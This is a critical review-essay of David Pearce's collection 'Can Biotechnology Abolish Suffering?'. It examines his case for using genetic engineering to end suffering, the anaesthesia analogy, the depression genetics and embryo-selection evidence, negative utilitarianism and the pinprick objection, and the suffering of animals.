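# David Pearce's Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?

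## What the book is and how it addresses a general reader

*Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) is a collection of twenty essays by the British philosopher David Pearce. He argues that people can and should use biotechnology, above all genetic engineering, to end suffering in every creature capable of it. He calls this proposal the abolitionist project. Magnus Vinding, a Danish writer on ethics, chose and edited the essays, and the Neuroethics Foundation in North Carolina published them.

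Pearce studied philosophy at Brasenose College, Oxford, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In 1995 he published his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* online, and in 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), which advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits. He has run websites about biological remedies for suffering ever since.

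The book's contents come from those websites. The earliest essays date from 2000, and Pearce was still revising one of them in 2017. The lead essay began as a talk. A 2007 blog post, *Going toward freedom from pain and suffering*, reproduces the opening of a text that Pearce adapted from talks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a happiness conference. The essay in the book starts in nearly the same words, with "talk" changed to "essay". It still reads like a talk, with numbered points and questions addressed to the audience.

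In a preface dated August 2017, Vinding describes his selection as the essays he considers most important and takes the blame for any bad choices. He adds that all of them had appeared on Pearce's sites but none in book form, although "The Biointelligence Explosion" came out in 2012 as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic volume from Springer. The contents page dates the essay "2012/2016", so Vinding presumably reprinted a revised version. With this small error he undersells the collection, since an academic publisher's editors had already accepted at least one of the essays.

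The book has five parts and two appendices:

- Part I, "The Abolitionist Project" (six essays): biotechnology can end suffering, people with very different values have reason to want this, and the usual objections fail.
- Part II, "Bioethics" (six essays): preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, with consequences for how many people there should be.
- Part III, "Non-Human Animals" (four essays): humans should stop harming animals and start helping them, wild ones included.
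- Part IV, "Consciousness" (two essays): a speculative theory of what consciousness is, on which digital computers will not have any worth the name.
- Part V, "The Sentience Explosion" (two essays): the superintelligence to expect is a line of humans who edit their own biology.
- Appendices: replies to objections, then questions and answers.

### The terms Pearce relies on

A few terms recur in almost every essay. The hedonic treadmill is the tendency of mood to drift back to a personal average after good or bad events. That average is the hedonic set-point, and twin studies suggest that people partly inherit it. Hedonic zero is the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience.

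Pearce wants recalibration, which means raising people's emotional set-point while keeping the ups and downs around it, rather than making everyone uniformly ecstatic. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone whose mood swings between −3 and +5 around an average of +1 might instead swing between +6 and +14 around an average of +10. The range is still eight points, so a bad decision still feels worse than a good one, but nothing falls below zero. Pearce calls a range of feeling that lies wholly above zero "gradients of bliss", and he thinks that feeling less good could serve as the signal that pain provides now.

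Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he thinks preventing suffering always takes priority over creating happiness, whereas classical utilitarians think we should maximise happiness minus suffering.

### How the book approaches a sceptic

Vinding opens the preface by describing his initial skepticism. He came across Pearce in late 2013 through a YouTube video and recalls thinking that it all sounded simplistic, and "who does this guy think he is?", but he kept reading. This is a friendly opening for skeptical readers because it doesn't require them to agree right away.

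Vinding then argues that everything a person experiences, including the world that seems to lie outside, is a physical state inside that person's head. Suffering is therefore a physical state too, produced by structures that genes build. If the genes were changed, those structures need not form, so he concludes that abolishing suffering is fundamentally an engineering problem. Many scientifically minded readers will accept the first step, but the last needs more support than the preface gives. A physical state can be so closely tied to learning, caution and attachment that nobody can remove it without affecting them, and whether suffering is like that is an empirical question that calling the problem "engineering" doesn't settle. Vinding does make clear that Pearce also wants action on social causes of suffering, such as discrimination.

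Pearce's own introduction begins with the happiness that could follow the end of suffering, which Vinding calls "frosting on the cake". He asks readers to think of their best "peak experience" and tells them that everyday life could be better than that. He waits until the third paragraph to admit to being "what is known, uninvitingly, as a negative utilitarian", and soon adds that nobody need be a utilitarian of any kind to support the project. He also says that his imagination often fails when he tries to picture a world without misery.

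The claim that one need not be a utilitarian to support the project is partly fair, but it holds better for the project's early stages than for its end point. Anyone who thinks needless suffering is bad has a reason to want much less of it, but may not want to eliminate all suffering. A person can favour better treatment for depression and still think that grief is the fitting response to a friend's death, and that a life that could not contain it would be missing something.

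### The Huxley essay

In "Brave New World?" (2000), Pearce responds to a comparison many readers make between his proposals and Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel, in which a world state keeps its citizens content with conditioning, casual sex and a drug called soma. He complains that people reflexively answer any plan to raise happiness by chemical or genetic means with "It's *Brave New World*!", and that this reflex has delayed useful research. He replies that Huxley's citizens are a poor example of what he has in mind.

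In Huxley's novel, soma acts like a tranquilliser or an opiate. Lenina takes half a gramme to sit through a dull lecture without listening. Linda develops a tolerance, works up to twenty grammes a day and dies of an overdose. The state has not got rid of suffering either. Its nurseries condition small children with electric shocks and loud noises, Bernard Marx is chronically discontented, and crowds gather to watch the Savage's misery for fun. These people take soma because they still feel bad. Their range of mood is narrower than ours at both ends, whereas Pearce wants to move the range upwards.

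Pearce then answers the charges one at a time. He argues that a happy society would not stagnate, because stronger dopamine function widens the range of things a person finds rewarding, so happier people explore more and get stuck less. He also denies that happiness would make people stupid and docile. The amphetamines that armies gave their troops in the Second World War did not pacify them, he notes, and the drugs that do subdue people are antipsychotics such as chlorpromazine, which typically lower mood. His neatest reply is to the claim that joy needs misery as a contrast. People in chronic pain do not need spells of comfort to know that they are suffering, so it is hard to see why happy people would need spells of misery to know that they are happy.

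The essay succeeds in its narrow aim of showing that soma is a bad model for gradients of bliss, and that rejecting them because of soma is a mistake. It does much less to show that they are possible. Pearce compares a fictional drug with known defects to a future one that has none by definition. He writes that lasting bliss will follow so long as the right receptors trigger the right cascades under the right versions of the right genes, and he calls this "a technical problem with a technical solution". His real-world evidence is also mixed, since he grants that full-blown mania wrecks other people's lives.

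Pearce is weaker still on grief. He raises the objection through a friend who would be sad if you died but would not let it spoil the whole day. He replies that future drugs and genes could make people kinder, which addresses selfishness but not whether sorrow is sometimes the right thing to feel. Readers may also wince at his hope that the internet would become a vast free market in mood-altering drugs, which has aged badly after years of counterfeit pills sold online.

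### The anaesthesia analogy

"Utopian Surgery" (2004, revised in 2008) moves from fiction to history and is the more persuasive of the two essays. Before ether (1846) and chloroform (1847), painless surgery seemed as fanciful as life without suffering seems now. When it arrived, a minority objected. Pearce reports their arguments that God intended pain, that it built character, that it helped doctors to diagnose, that it belonged to the "life force", and that an unconscious patient lost dignity and self-control. Hardly anyone believes these things about surgery today, and Pearce suggests that our descendants may find our defences of emotional pain just as quaint.

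Pearce is fair to those who doubted that early anaesthesia was safe. In Victorian Britain, chloroform killed about 1 in 2,500 people who had it and ether about 1 in 15,000, while surgical anaesthesia in the modern United Kingdom kills roughly 1 in 250,000. He also concedes that religious opposition was "neither as widespread nor as organised" as some historians later suggested, though this is easy to miss among his many examples of clergymen denouncing anaesthesia.

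Historians have gone further than Pearce does. Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, found that objectors mostly wanted to keep pain because they thought it necessary for survival or useful in diagnosis. Farr calls the religious opposition a myth of historiography and says the whole controversy lasted less than fifteen years. Much of the story comes from James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh obstetrician who introduced chloroform and published a reply to religious objections in December 1847. Swanson, Albin and colleagues (2004), in *Military Opposition and Religious Objections to Anesthetics, 1846-1848*, name religious leaders who took Simpson's side, including Thomas Chalmers of the Free Church of Scotland and Abraham De Sola, Canada's first rabbi. Even BLTC Research, which Pearce founded, says on its anaesthesia site that Simpson tended to exaggerate the hostility.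 However, records of the Edinburgh maternity hospital show that anaesthesia in childbirth was markedly more common in the eleven months after Simpson's pamphlet than in the eleven before, which fits the idea that the pamphlet overcame some resistance. Chloroform had arrived only about six weeks before the pamphlet, though, and that could account for part of the rise.

Two of Pearce's most vivid examples are doubtful. In one, he quotes the nineteenth-century historian A. D. White on Eufame Macalyane, whom the Edinburgh authorities supposedly burned in 1591 for seeking pain relief in childbirth. According to *The deep sleep of Adam* (2008), a blog post that quotes the Privy Council register, she died after a witchcraft trial that was mainly about a plot to drown the king, and the childbirth spell was a minor charge among dozens. The blog is a weak source, but the register entry it reproduces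 supports the correction.

The other example is Zurich, whose city fathers are said to have outlawed anaesthesia because it was an attempt to escape the curse of original sin. Pearce's source is the American magazine *Harper's*, in 1865. *The End of Suffering*, in *Philosophy Now*, repeats the claim, but no historian seems to have confirmed or refuted it. Swiss surgeons took up ether early. *The development of anesthesia in german-speaking regions in the 19th century* (Schwarz, 1991) records an operation under ether in Bern on 23 January 1847. The Zurich ban is best treated as an anecdote until somebody finds the decree.

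The historians' correction actually helps Pearce. The opponents Farr describes thought that pain served a necessary function. They were wrong about surgery, but that view is still the most serious objection to the abolitionist project. If they had mainly been quoting Genesis, their defeat would tell a secular reader very little about present-day objections.

But the reasons they were wrong do not easily apply to Pearce's proposal. Anaesthesia switches pain off for a short time while other people look after the patient's body, and then the patient wakes up. The Boston operation of October 1846 lasted about ten minutes. Pearce proposes to remove the capacity for suffering altogether, by changing the genes of people who do not exist yet. He lists several differences between the two cases, but he leaves out permanence, and all the differences he lists favour his side. He says, for example, that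 his methods would sharpen awareness rather than dull it, and give people more control rather than require them to surrender it. He does ask whether emotional pain might be indispensable as a warning, answers "Perhaps so", and suggests substitutes such as implanted sensors and dips in a raised mood. These are hopes about future biology, and the history of ether cannot support them.

Stephanie Snow's *Operations Without Pain* (2006) describes a long Victorian dispute about whether the risks of anaesthesia outweighed its benefits, in which patients pressed for it even when their surgeons advised against it. Evidence came in within months. Simpson's hospital figures put deaths after amputation at 29 in 100 before ether and 23 in 100 afterwards, although many doctors trusted their own experience more than his statistics. By the 1860s the dispute was largely settled. A change to the human germline,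 by contrast, would give its first full results a lifetime later, and nobody could withdraw it from the people who already carried it.

The history of anaesthesia also includes cases where caution was right. In 1856 the London anaesthetist John Snow began using amylene, which was pleasanter to breathe than ether and caused less vomiting. Although he had done more than fifty animal experiments, two of his roughly 230 patients died, and he went back to chloroform. Pearce himself gives a grimmer example. Surgeons once mistook curare, which paralyses the muscles, for an anaesthetic, and a few patients lay awake and motionless during their operations. Opponents of painless surgery lost the general argument, but people who questioned particular methods were often right, and the abolitionist project is for now a proposal about methods that nobody has tried.

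### Editions, readers and length

The full text is free as a PDF on Pearce's website, with copyright dates of 2017 and 2018, and there is also an e-book. The library service Hoopla lists a 2019 audiobook that runs 17 hours and 37 minutes, and Audible lists Brandon Woodall as the narrator. The book appeared on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, on 8 February 2019. One reader there praised the "lucid writing" and regretted that there was no printed copy.

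That comment seems to be the closest thing to a review the book has had. Pearce's ideas have received more attention than this collection of them. The article in Philosophy Now draws the anaesthesia comparison and says he wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*. A critic for The New Atlantis answered one of his conference talks at Harvard and dismissed it as a "rehashing of ideas already widely discussed". Both pieces appeared before the book, so neither could have reviewed it. Farsight, the magazine of a Copenhagen futures institute, interviewed him about the abolitionist project and reported that people often greet it with unease. The lack of reviews is not very surprising, since anyone who wants to argue with one of these essays can go to the web version, which in most cases had been online for years.

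The book mostly suits general readers if they take it one essay at a time. The introduction and "The Abolitionist Project" need no background, and a newcomer can get the core of the case from those two. Reading from cover to cover is hard going. The PDF runs to about 1.25 million characters, including bare web addresses between paragraphs. Because Pearce wrote each piece to stand alone, he explains the hedonic treadmill repeatedly. He can also switch abruptly to technical language such as "selective mu-opioid agonists and enkephalinase-inhibitors", and "Utopian Surgery" gives a long history of anaesthetics, from the Scythians onwards, before it begins its argument about suffering. The order of the essays also makes the book harder to read. Vinding calls Pearce's view of perception the "master key" to his philosophy, but the essay he recommends for it is in Part IV, and the replies to objections,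 which a sceptic would probably want first, are at the very back.

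## How genetic engineering is supposed to end human suffering

Pearce makes his technical case in the lead essay, "The Abolitionist Project" (2007). He argues that each person has a partly inherited hedonic set-point, and that better living conditions can't lift mood past the limit that genes impose. Ending suffering therefore means changing brains directly, and he knows of three ways: electrodes, drugs and genetic engineering, which he prefers. He thinks genetic engineering need not make people stupid or reckless, because intelligent behaviour requires differences in feeling, but none of those feelings has to be bad.

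The inherited set-point is the least controversial part of the argument. Pearce's claim about living conditions is shakier. He writes that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth might leave people no happier, on average, than their hunter-gatherer ancestors, though he admits this is hard to prove. His evidence is that suicide rates typically fall in wartime, and that people paralysed in accidents seem about as happy six months later as they were before. Yet he also says that prolonged, uncontrollable stress can lower a person's set-point. If so, protecting people from the bad conditions that cause it matters a good deal, even on his own account. His argument still works with the weaker claim that no social reform would eliminate suffering altogether, which is hard to deny because some causes of suffering, such as unrequited love, would remain even in a perfectly just society.

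### Electrodes, drugs and genes

"Wireheading" means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. Pearce says the pleasure doesn't fade with use, harms nobody else, and banishes both physical and psychological pain. But wireheads have no wish to raise children, so a population of them would not last. The pleasure is also the same whatever happens, so it carries no information about the world. A wirehead in a burning house, for example, would feel no reason to leave.

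Designer drugs could in principle be subtler. Pearce imagines one whose users would adjust their own intake to a steady level, as smokers do with nicotine, and not keep raising the dose. He says drug-based solutions have all kinds of pitfalls, which he thinks science can overcome, but he doesn't try to show how. He moves on from drugs because he thinks even a keen abolitionist would hesitate to give every child a cocktail of them from birth and for life. He would rather correct whatever makes the drugs necessary.

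The remaining option is to change our genes. Pearce points to a small minority of people, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are exceedingly happy nearly all the time without being manic. He describes them as energetic, productive and responsive to their surroundings. He asks what would happen if a whole civilisation chose to be hyperthymic, and then went further by adding extra copies of the genes responsible.

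Pearce gives two laboratory examples in "Utopian Neuroscience" (2008). In one, experimenters used gene therapy to increase opioid receptors about a thousandfold on the nerve cells that carry pain signals from an arthritic joint, and the pain went away. In the other, mice with an extra copy of a gene for a receptor involved in learning became cleverer but also chronically more sensitive to pain. Pearce calls this "a nasty example" and moves on, but it deserves more attention because genes usually do several jobs, and turning one up for a good reason may also have unwanted effects.

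### Why differences in feeling might be enough

Pearce's project depends on the idea that feeling better or worse can guide a creature even if it never feels bad. He borrows a definition of information as a "difference that makes a difference". A thermostat works equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and on his view a mind works equally well wherever its range of feeling sits, as long as good and bad events still raise and lower its mood. He notes that some people with chronic pain or lifelong depression live almost entirely below hedonic zero, and that gradations of misery still guide what they do. He suggests that gradations of pleasure could guide behavior in the same way.

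People could also keep their preferences after the change. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still prefer Mozart, while enjoying both much more than anyone does now.

Hyperthymic people are Pearce's best evidence, and they refute the crude view that very happy people can't function. But they better support the case for raising people's average mood than the case for eliminating every feeling worse than neutral. Pearce himself says they are not uniformly happy, and in these essays he cites nobody who has lived an ordinary, safe life without ever feeling worse than neutral. In "High-Tech Jainism" (2014), he writes that there is no evidence that empathy or good character is rarer among the hyperthymic than among depressives, which is a weaker claim than having evidence that these traits are equally common in both groups.

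Physical pain is harder to abolish than other suffering, because people born unable to feel it burn and injure themselves without noticing, sometimes fatally. Pearce accepts this and has two answers.

The modest option is to recalibrate pain sensitivity. Versions of SCN9A, a gene that codes for a sodium channel in pain-sensing nerves, make people more or less sensitive to pain, and parents could choose a low-pain version for their children. People with high pain tolerance don't suffer the dangerous injuries that people who feel no pain do. Pearce acknowledges that recalibration "doesn't actually abolish suffering, it just diminishes its prevalence and intensity", and that abolition would take a far more radical shift of the whole scale.

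His other answer, which he calls the Cyborg Solution, is for implants and other devices to take over the detection of bodily damage. A robot can avoid corrosive acid without feeling agony, so the function of pain must be separable from the feeling, at least in machines.

Both answers face a problem with urgency. A robot programmed to avoid acid has no choice, but a person with a warning light on their wrist can finish the tennis match first. Pain works so well partly because it is very hard to attend to anything else until it stops. A dip in pleasure could presumably be made just as hard to ignore, but it might then no longer be pleasant. Pearce assumes that suffering is a particular raw feel, and much of the feasibility argument depends on this. If he is right, an alarm that is pleasant but hard to ignore is at least conceivable. If suffering is instead just a state that a creature desperately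 wants to get out of, any alarm strong enough to replace pain would be pain again.

Drug developers have made some progress on the sodium channels. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller that blocks a close relative of the SCN9A channel, for moderate to severe acute pain in adults. The drug is useful for surgical patients, but its effects wear off, so it is more like ether and chloroform than a redesign of the species.

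### What parents would choose

Even if genetic engineering could end suffering, people might not use it that way. Pearce jokes that building a thousand-metre cube of tofu is also technically feasible. In "The Reproductive Revolution" (2009) and "High-Tech Jainism", he argues that nobody needs to plan the change. He expects that parents will soon be able to choose among embryos, and later to edit them. Most parents want happy children, who are more fun to raise and more likely to succeed. Those children will then choose for their own children, and the average hedonic set-point will gradually rise through billions of private decisions.

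He supports this with "a few straw polls" conducted over the years. When asked to set a future child's temperament on a ten-point scale, most people choose 8 or 9, and many choose 10. In the later essay, the scale runs from −10 (chronic severe depression) to +10 (lifelong bliss), and the average answer is +7 or +8. The two results agree quite well, because +7 on the longer scale is equivalent to 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Pearce calls the polls unscientific and the parental-choice argument neither rigorous nor decisive.

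Even taken at face value, though, the polls don't support an endless rise in happiness. Most of Pearce's respondents chose less than the maximum. If they want an 8 for its own sake, the rise ends when everyone is an 8. It would continue only if parents wanted children happier than themselves, however happy they already were, and his question didn't test this. He concedes that nobody knows where the process would level off.

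The polls also left out the cost and physical burden of choosing an embryo, which requires IVF, including hormone injections, a procedure to collect the eggs and laboratory work. Pearce expects access to spread quickly because genetic information, like music files, costs almost nothing to copy, but cheap sequencing doesn't make IVF cheap. A parent who would happily turn a dial to 8 might not go through IVF to turn it slightly.

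Pearce has a good reply to the common worry that parents of designer babies would cancel out each other's gains. If every parent chose a taller child, nobody would gain, because the advantage of height lies mostly in being taller than other people. Happiness is different because cheerful people lose nothing when others become more cheerful too.

Pearce acknowledges many dangers. Prejudice might lead parents to select against genes that make a child more likely to be gay. Removing the variants behind bipolar disorder or autism might leave the world with fewer artists and scientists. Coercive eugenics could return, although he thinks it unlikely, partly because the internet makes dictatorship harder, a claim that was easier to believe in 2009 than it is now.

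The objection Pearce takes most seriously is that people will go on having babies by accident, and that billions of others will refuse the technology for religious or moral reasons. He calls this "a powerful argument". In reply, he predicts that medicine will eventually defeat ageing, so the planet will fill up with people who don't die and governments will have to ration births. He imagines compulsory long-acting contraception from an early age. He admits that the prediction sounds "truly sinister", but trusts that the controls would be democratic. He thinks nobody would deliberately create a person prone to misery in a world where each birth is a rare public event.

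Parental choice might raise average well-being without central direction. But to end suffering entirely, Pearce also needs a cure for ageing and state control of reproduction. This is very like the world plan that his forecast was supposed not to need, and many readers who like the earlier part of his argument will find it repellent.

### The genes then and now

In "The Reproductive Revolution", Pearce insists that talk of choosing children's temperaments "isn't premature". His example of something parents might choose is 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that affects how the brain handles serotonin and comes in a short and a long version. He writes that people with two short copies have an 80 per cent chance of depression if they go through three or more bad events in five years, compared with 30 per cent for people with the long version.

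The idea came from Avshalom Caspi and colleagues, who reported in *Influence of life stress on depression* (2003) that stressful events did more harm to people with a short copy. The 80 and 30 per cent figures probably come from a smaller follow-up, *Life events, first depression onset and the serotonin transporter gene* (2006), in which Wilhelm, Mitchell, Niven and colleagues tracked a group of trainee teachers in Sydney for 25 years. They tested the DNA of 127 of them and found that 27 had two short copies. Their percentages imply that about 22 of the 127 had experienced three or more bad events in the relevant five years. If short-short carriers were as common among those 22 as in the whole group, the 80 per cent figure is based on about five people.

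Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested such claims in a study described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019). They took the 18 genes that researchers had most often linked to depression and looked for effects in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. 5-HTTLPR had no detectable effect, either alone or in combination with trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The only variant to show a small effect was in COMT, a gene that Pearce also mentions, and each copy of its more favourable version lowered depression scores by less than 2 per cent. Childhood abuse, by contrast, was associated with about two-thirds higher odds of depression, which counts against the view that circumstances hardly matter.

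Pearce wasn't careless by the standards of the time. He cites a 2011 meta-analysis that supported the serotonin link, and he says plainly that there is no single gene "for" depression. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, Keller stressed that depression is still heritable, but through a great many variants that each have very little effect. This undermines Pearce's example but not his principle, and without the example, "premature" looks like the right word for 2009.

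The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium has since shown that the genetic influence on depression is spread across many variants. Its *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people who had had major depression with more than 4.3 million who had not. Adding up a person's variants gives a genetic score, which explains up to 5.8 per cent of the differences in liability to depression among people of European ancestry. If one person with depression is compared with one without, the person with depression has the higher score about 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The score did not predict depression in the largest sample of people with African ancestry, which is a serious limitation for a technology meant to serve the whole species.

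Genetic scores for happier traits do no better. *Genetic predisposition for negative affect predicts mental health burden* tested scores for well-being, personality and psychiatric conditions, which explained between 0 and 5.6 per cent of the differences in people's traits and symptoms. *A meta-analysis of genome-wide studies of resilience in the German population* reports a correlation of only −0.07 between a genetic score for neuroticism and people's resilience, so the score explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in resilience.

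What could parents do with such a score? As an illustration, suppose a couple has five embryos and picks the one with the best score for depression. The expected gain, in standard deviations, is

1.163 × √(R² ÷ 2)

where R² is the share of differences that the score explains. The 1.163 is how far the best of five random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, and the division by two is there because siblings vary only about half as much as strangers do. With R² at 0.058, the gain is about 0.20 standard deviations. For a couple at average risk, this would cut the child's lifetime chance of major depression from 15 per cent to roughly 11 per cent, assuming that the score works as well between siblings as it does between strangers, which is probably optimistic.

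Some parents would reasonably want a gain of that size, but it is tiny next to what Pearce has in mind, and better data will help less than one might expect. The common variants that such studies measure account for only 8.4 per cent of differences in liability to depression, according to *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations*, so a perfect score built from them would raise the gain only to 0.24 standard deviations. Even a score that captured the 37 per cent heritability estimated from twin and family studies would raise it only to half a standard deviation.

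By 2025 American companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics were already selling this kind of embryo screening, which gives parents genetic scores for their IVF embryos. Editing is much further behind. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, targeting a single gene, and a court later sent him to prison. Changing mood would require editing hundreds or thousands of variants, and nobody understands what most of them do. Pearce says that his higher ceilings and floors would need "true genomic rewrites rather than simple preimplantation screening", but no laboratory knows which changes to make.

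### Three objections to superhappiness

In "Utopian Neuroscience," Pearce sets the engineering aside and answers ten objections to raising mood without limit. Three of them concern whether a life above hedonic zero would be good.

One objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an Experience Machine that could give its users any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, so it seems they care about more than how life feels. Pearce's reply works as a defence of recalibration. He argues that, unlike the machine, a higher set-point doesn't swap the world for a fantasy. If anything, it brings people closer to the world, since happy people tend to have full social lives while depressed people withdraw.

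But Pearce also writes that the traditional way to produce beauty is to make a painting, while the "advanced" way is to find the brain activity behind aesthetic experience and amplify it. He has similar plans for humour and religious awe. He argues that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, so an amplified response isn't mistaken. That may be right, but someone who finds everything a billion times more beautiful because their brain was changed is enjoying something other than the painting. This was Nozick's objection, and it applies to Pearce again here.

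Another objection is that permanently happy people would respond inappropriately to bad news, for example by staying cheerful after a friend fell under a bus. Pearce gives a better answer here than in the Huxley essay. He would want his death to diminish his friends' well-being, because otherwise he would find it hard to think of them as friends, but he wouldn't want them to suffer. On this view, one can't decently ask for more than a dip in their happiness. There is something right about this, and dying people often do tell their families not to grieve too much. But this answer considers what the dying person wants, and the bereaved may still think they owe the dead more than a brief, slight drop in happiness.

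The last worry is that a contented civilisation would get permanently stuck in a state that is pleasant but far short of what it could have been. Pearce admits he can't rule this out. His remedy is the restless, curious happiness described in the Huxley essay, and he expects people who had it would settle the galaxy. Such happiness may help with ordinary stagnation.

In "The Reproductive Revolution", Pearce reassures readers that once suffering is impossible, we change "what it means for anything to 'go wrong'", because no surprise can hurt anyone. But people notice most of their mistakes because the mistakes hurt. A society without suffering would have to find its mistakes by reasoning alone, including those everyone enjoyed, and no one would be uncomfortable enough to insist on looking for them.

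## Why suffering comes first, and what is owed to animals

Pearce needs a moral argument that people should end suffering, since this wouldn't follow from their being able to. He gives one in the middle of "The Abolitionist Project". It has to cover other animals because he wants to end their suffering too.

Pearce begins with Shakespeare's remark that no philosopher ever bore toothache patiently. Someone who has just shut their hand in a door doesn't want to hear about friendship or great art. They may value both, but the pain comes first until it stops. Pearce then asks why pain should matter less when someone else feels it, or when our own has passed. Scientists aim for a view from nowhere, in which no person and no moment is special, and he thinks ethics should do the same. People two centuries ago could do little about most suffering, so he hesitates to call that suffering immoral. Once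 biotechnology can prevent agony, he argues, letting it continue becomes a choice, and we have as much reason to prevent anyone else's agony as our own.

A critic can reject the step from physics to ethics. Physics treats all times and places alike, but it doesn't include right and wrong, so no one can derive from it what they ought to do. In a note to "The Antispeciesist Revolution" (2012), Pearce admits to assuming that pleasure and pain reveal what is valuable, "for reasons we simply don't understand". The objection may not matter much in practice, because most people already believe that a stranger's agony counts.

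The argument's first step is easier to resist. Like agony, an addict's craving crowds out everything else while it lasts, but we don't conclude that the craving deserves priority. If impartiality means that no moment is privileged, moments of bliss count too, and we still need a reason to put suffering first. Besides, nobody drops everything for mild boredom, so even if we accept every step, the argument gives us a reason to end agony but not everything below hedonic zero.

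Pearce also argues that several moral and religious outlooks already commit people to the project. For classical utilitarians, it is "Bentham plus biotechnology". Buddhists put the relief of suffering at the centre of their religion, so he thinks they can hardly object in principle to genetic engineering if it works. Christians, Jews and Muslims believe in a merciful God, and he suggests it would be blasphemous to think God less benevolent than mortals can imagine being. Pluralists, who think many things matter, can keep their other values, because recalibration leaves most preferences intact. The appeal to theists is the weakest of these arguments, because believers already have to explain why a merciful God permits suffering, and their explanation (the growth of the soul, say) may also be a reason not to abolish it.

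### The pinprick and the end of the world

If preventing suffering always comes first, painlessly ending the world would seem to be the best thing to do. Nobody would be left to suffer, and the lost happiness wouldn't weigh against that. Simon Knutsson (2019) traces this objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view. R. N. Smart put it to negative utilitarians in English three years later. In "The Pinprick Argument" (2005), Pearce considers a more awkward version, about whether it would really be better if life had never arisen when the only unpleasant experience ever would be a single pinprick.

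Pearce considers several answers and criticises most of them. He calls it ad hoc to say that a pinprick is mere pain and not real suffering, because nobody can say where suffering starts. He thinks that accepting the conclusion makes a serious ethic look trivial. He is more comfortable pointing out that we don't live in the pinprick world, since about 800,000 people kill themselves every year. He doubts that philosophers who think no suffering could justify ending the world would be willing to test that view on themselves. Classical utilitarians, he argues, also have a pinprick problem, because if the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, one more pinprick would oblige them to favour destruction. None of these answers rescues negative utilitarianism (NU), and he admits that "it's unclear how the intellectual coherence of NU can be restored".

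Pearce gives a practical reply to the charge that negative utilitarianism implies we should end the world. Planning the extinction of all sentient life would cause distress, and the plan would not succeed. A negative utilitarian who argued for it would upset people for nothing, and so should argue against it. Pearce even suggests that negative utilitarians might do best to drop the label and openly promote happiness, which may explain the cheerful opening of his introduction.

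Toby Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, restated Smart's charge, including the point that even violent destruction would be justified under negative utilitarianism, because it would cause little pain compared with everyday life. Pearce replied the same year that once people have phased out suffering, negative utilitarians have no duties left and can support a blissful civilisation. He adds that they should even promote joy, because the thought of a joyless world depresses people and disappointment is a kind of suffering.

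Pearce thinks the classical utilitarian is the one who threatens the world. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible should want to convert all available matter, including people, into "utilitronium", a hypothetical substance arranged for maximum pleasure. They should then send out self-copying probes at nearly the speed of light to convert the surrounding galaxies. Pearce also imagines that a genie offers to make him more blissful every year, on the condition that you suffer growing agony. A classical utilitarian has to accept as long as the bliss grows faster than the agony.

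This is a fair criticism of classical utilitarianism. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* makes a similar one, that technology will one day produce pleasure without anything like a happy life. But criticizing classical utilitarianism doesn't defend negative utilitarianism, because a reader can reject both.

Pearce's direct reply to Ord works only in practice. A negative utilitarian can support a happy civilisation without having a reason to prefer one. If somebody could end all life instantly and without warning, nobody would be left to feel disappointed, and the centuries of suffering that Pearce expects before the project is complete would never happen. His theory counts that as the better outcome. His best practical point is that only humans or their successors could ever end the suffering of other animals, so human extinction would let it continue.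 That gives a negative utilitarian a good reason to want humans to survive for now, but no reason to want life to continue for its own sake.

The problem also arises without an apocalypse. *Reply to Gustafsson*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, discusses a choice between two worlds. In one, everyone gets a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else feels nothing good or bad. If pinpricks add up and the population is large enough, a negative utilitarian has to choose the world with the torture. The Center replies that classical utilitarianism faces worse cases, and it favours views that give overriding importance to extreme suffering.

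In *Against negative utilitarianism*, a critic on the EA Forum also treats this kind of view as the one worth arguing with, and calls the pure theory "trivially false". The toothache argument supports this kind of view much better than it supports pure negative utilitarianism, because the argument persuades only to the extent that toothache is awful. The view does require a somewhat arbitrary line between extreme suffering and the rest, which Pearce finds messy, but that seems a smaller drawback than choosing the torture.

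### Farms, elephants and lions

The argument from agony isn't limited to humans. Pearce claims that equally strong interests count equally, not that all animals are equal, and he thinks a pig is about as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk. He rejects the common assumption that cleverer creatures feel more, because terror and agony depend on old parts of the brain that we share with other mammals, whereas grammar and mathematics hardly feel like anything. This is a good reason not to treat intelligence as a measure of feeling, but it doesn't show that pigs and toddlers feel equally. The toddler's potential to become a rational adult doesn't justify treating the pig worse, since nobody would send a toddler to a factory farm even if a fatal illness meant the child would never grow up.

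Pearce puts animal farming first on his list because he considers it the largest source of severe suffering that people could easily avoid. Humans kill more than fifty billion animals a year. He says nobody is entitled to wait for a technological fix, but he doesn't expect moral argument alone to end animal farming. He relies on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Once it is cheaper and tastier than ordinary meat, he expects factory farms to collapse and people to find the case against cruelty more convincing, because accepting it will require no sacrifice.

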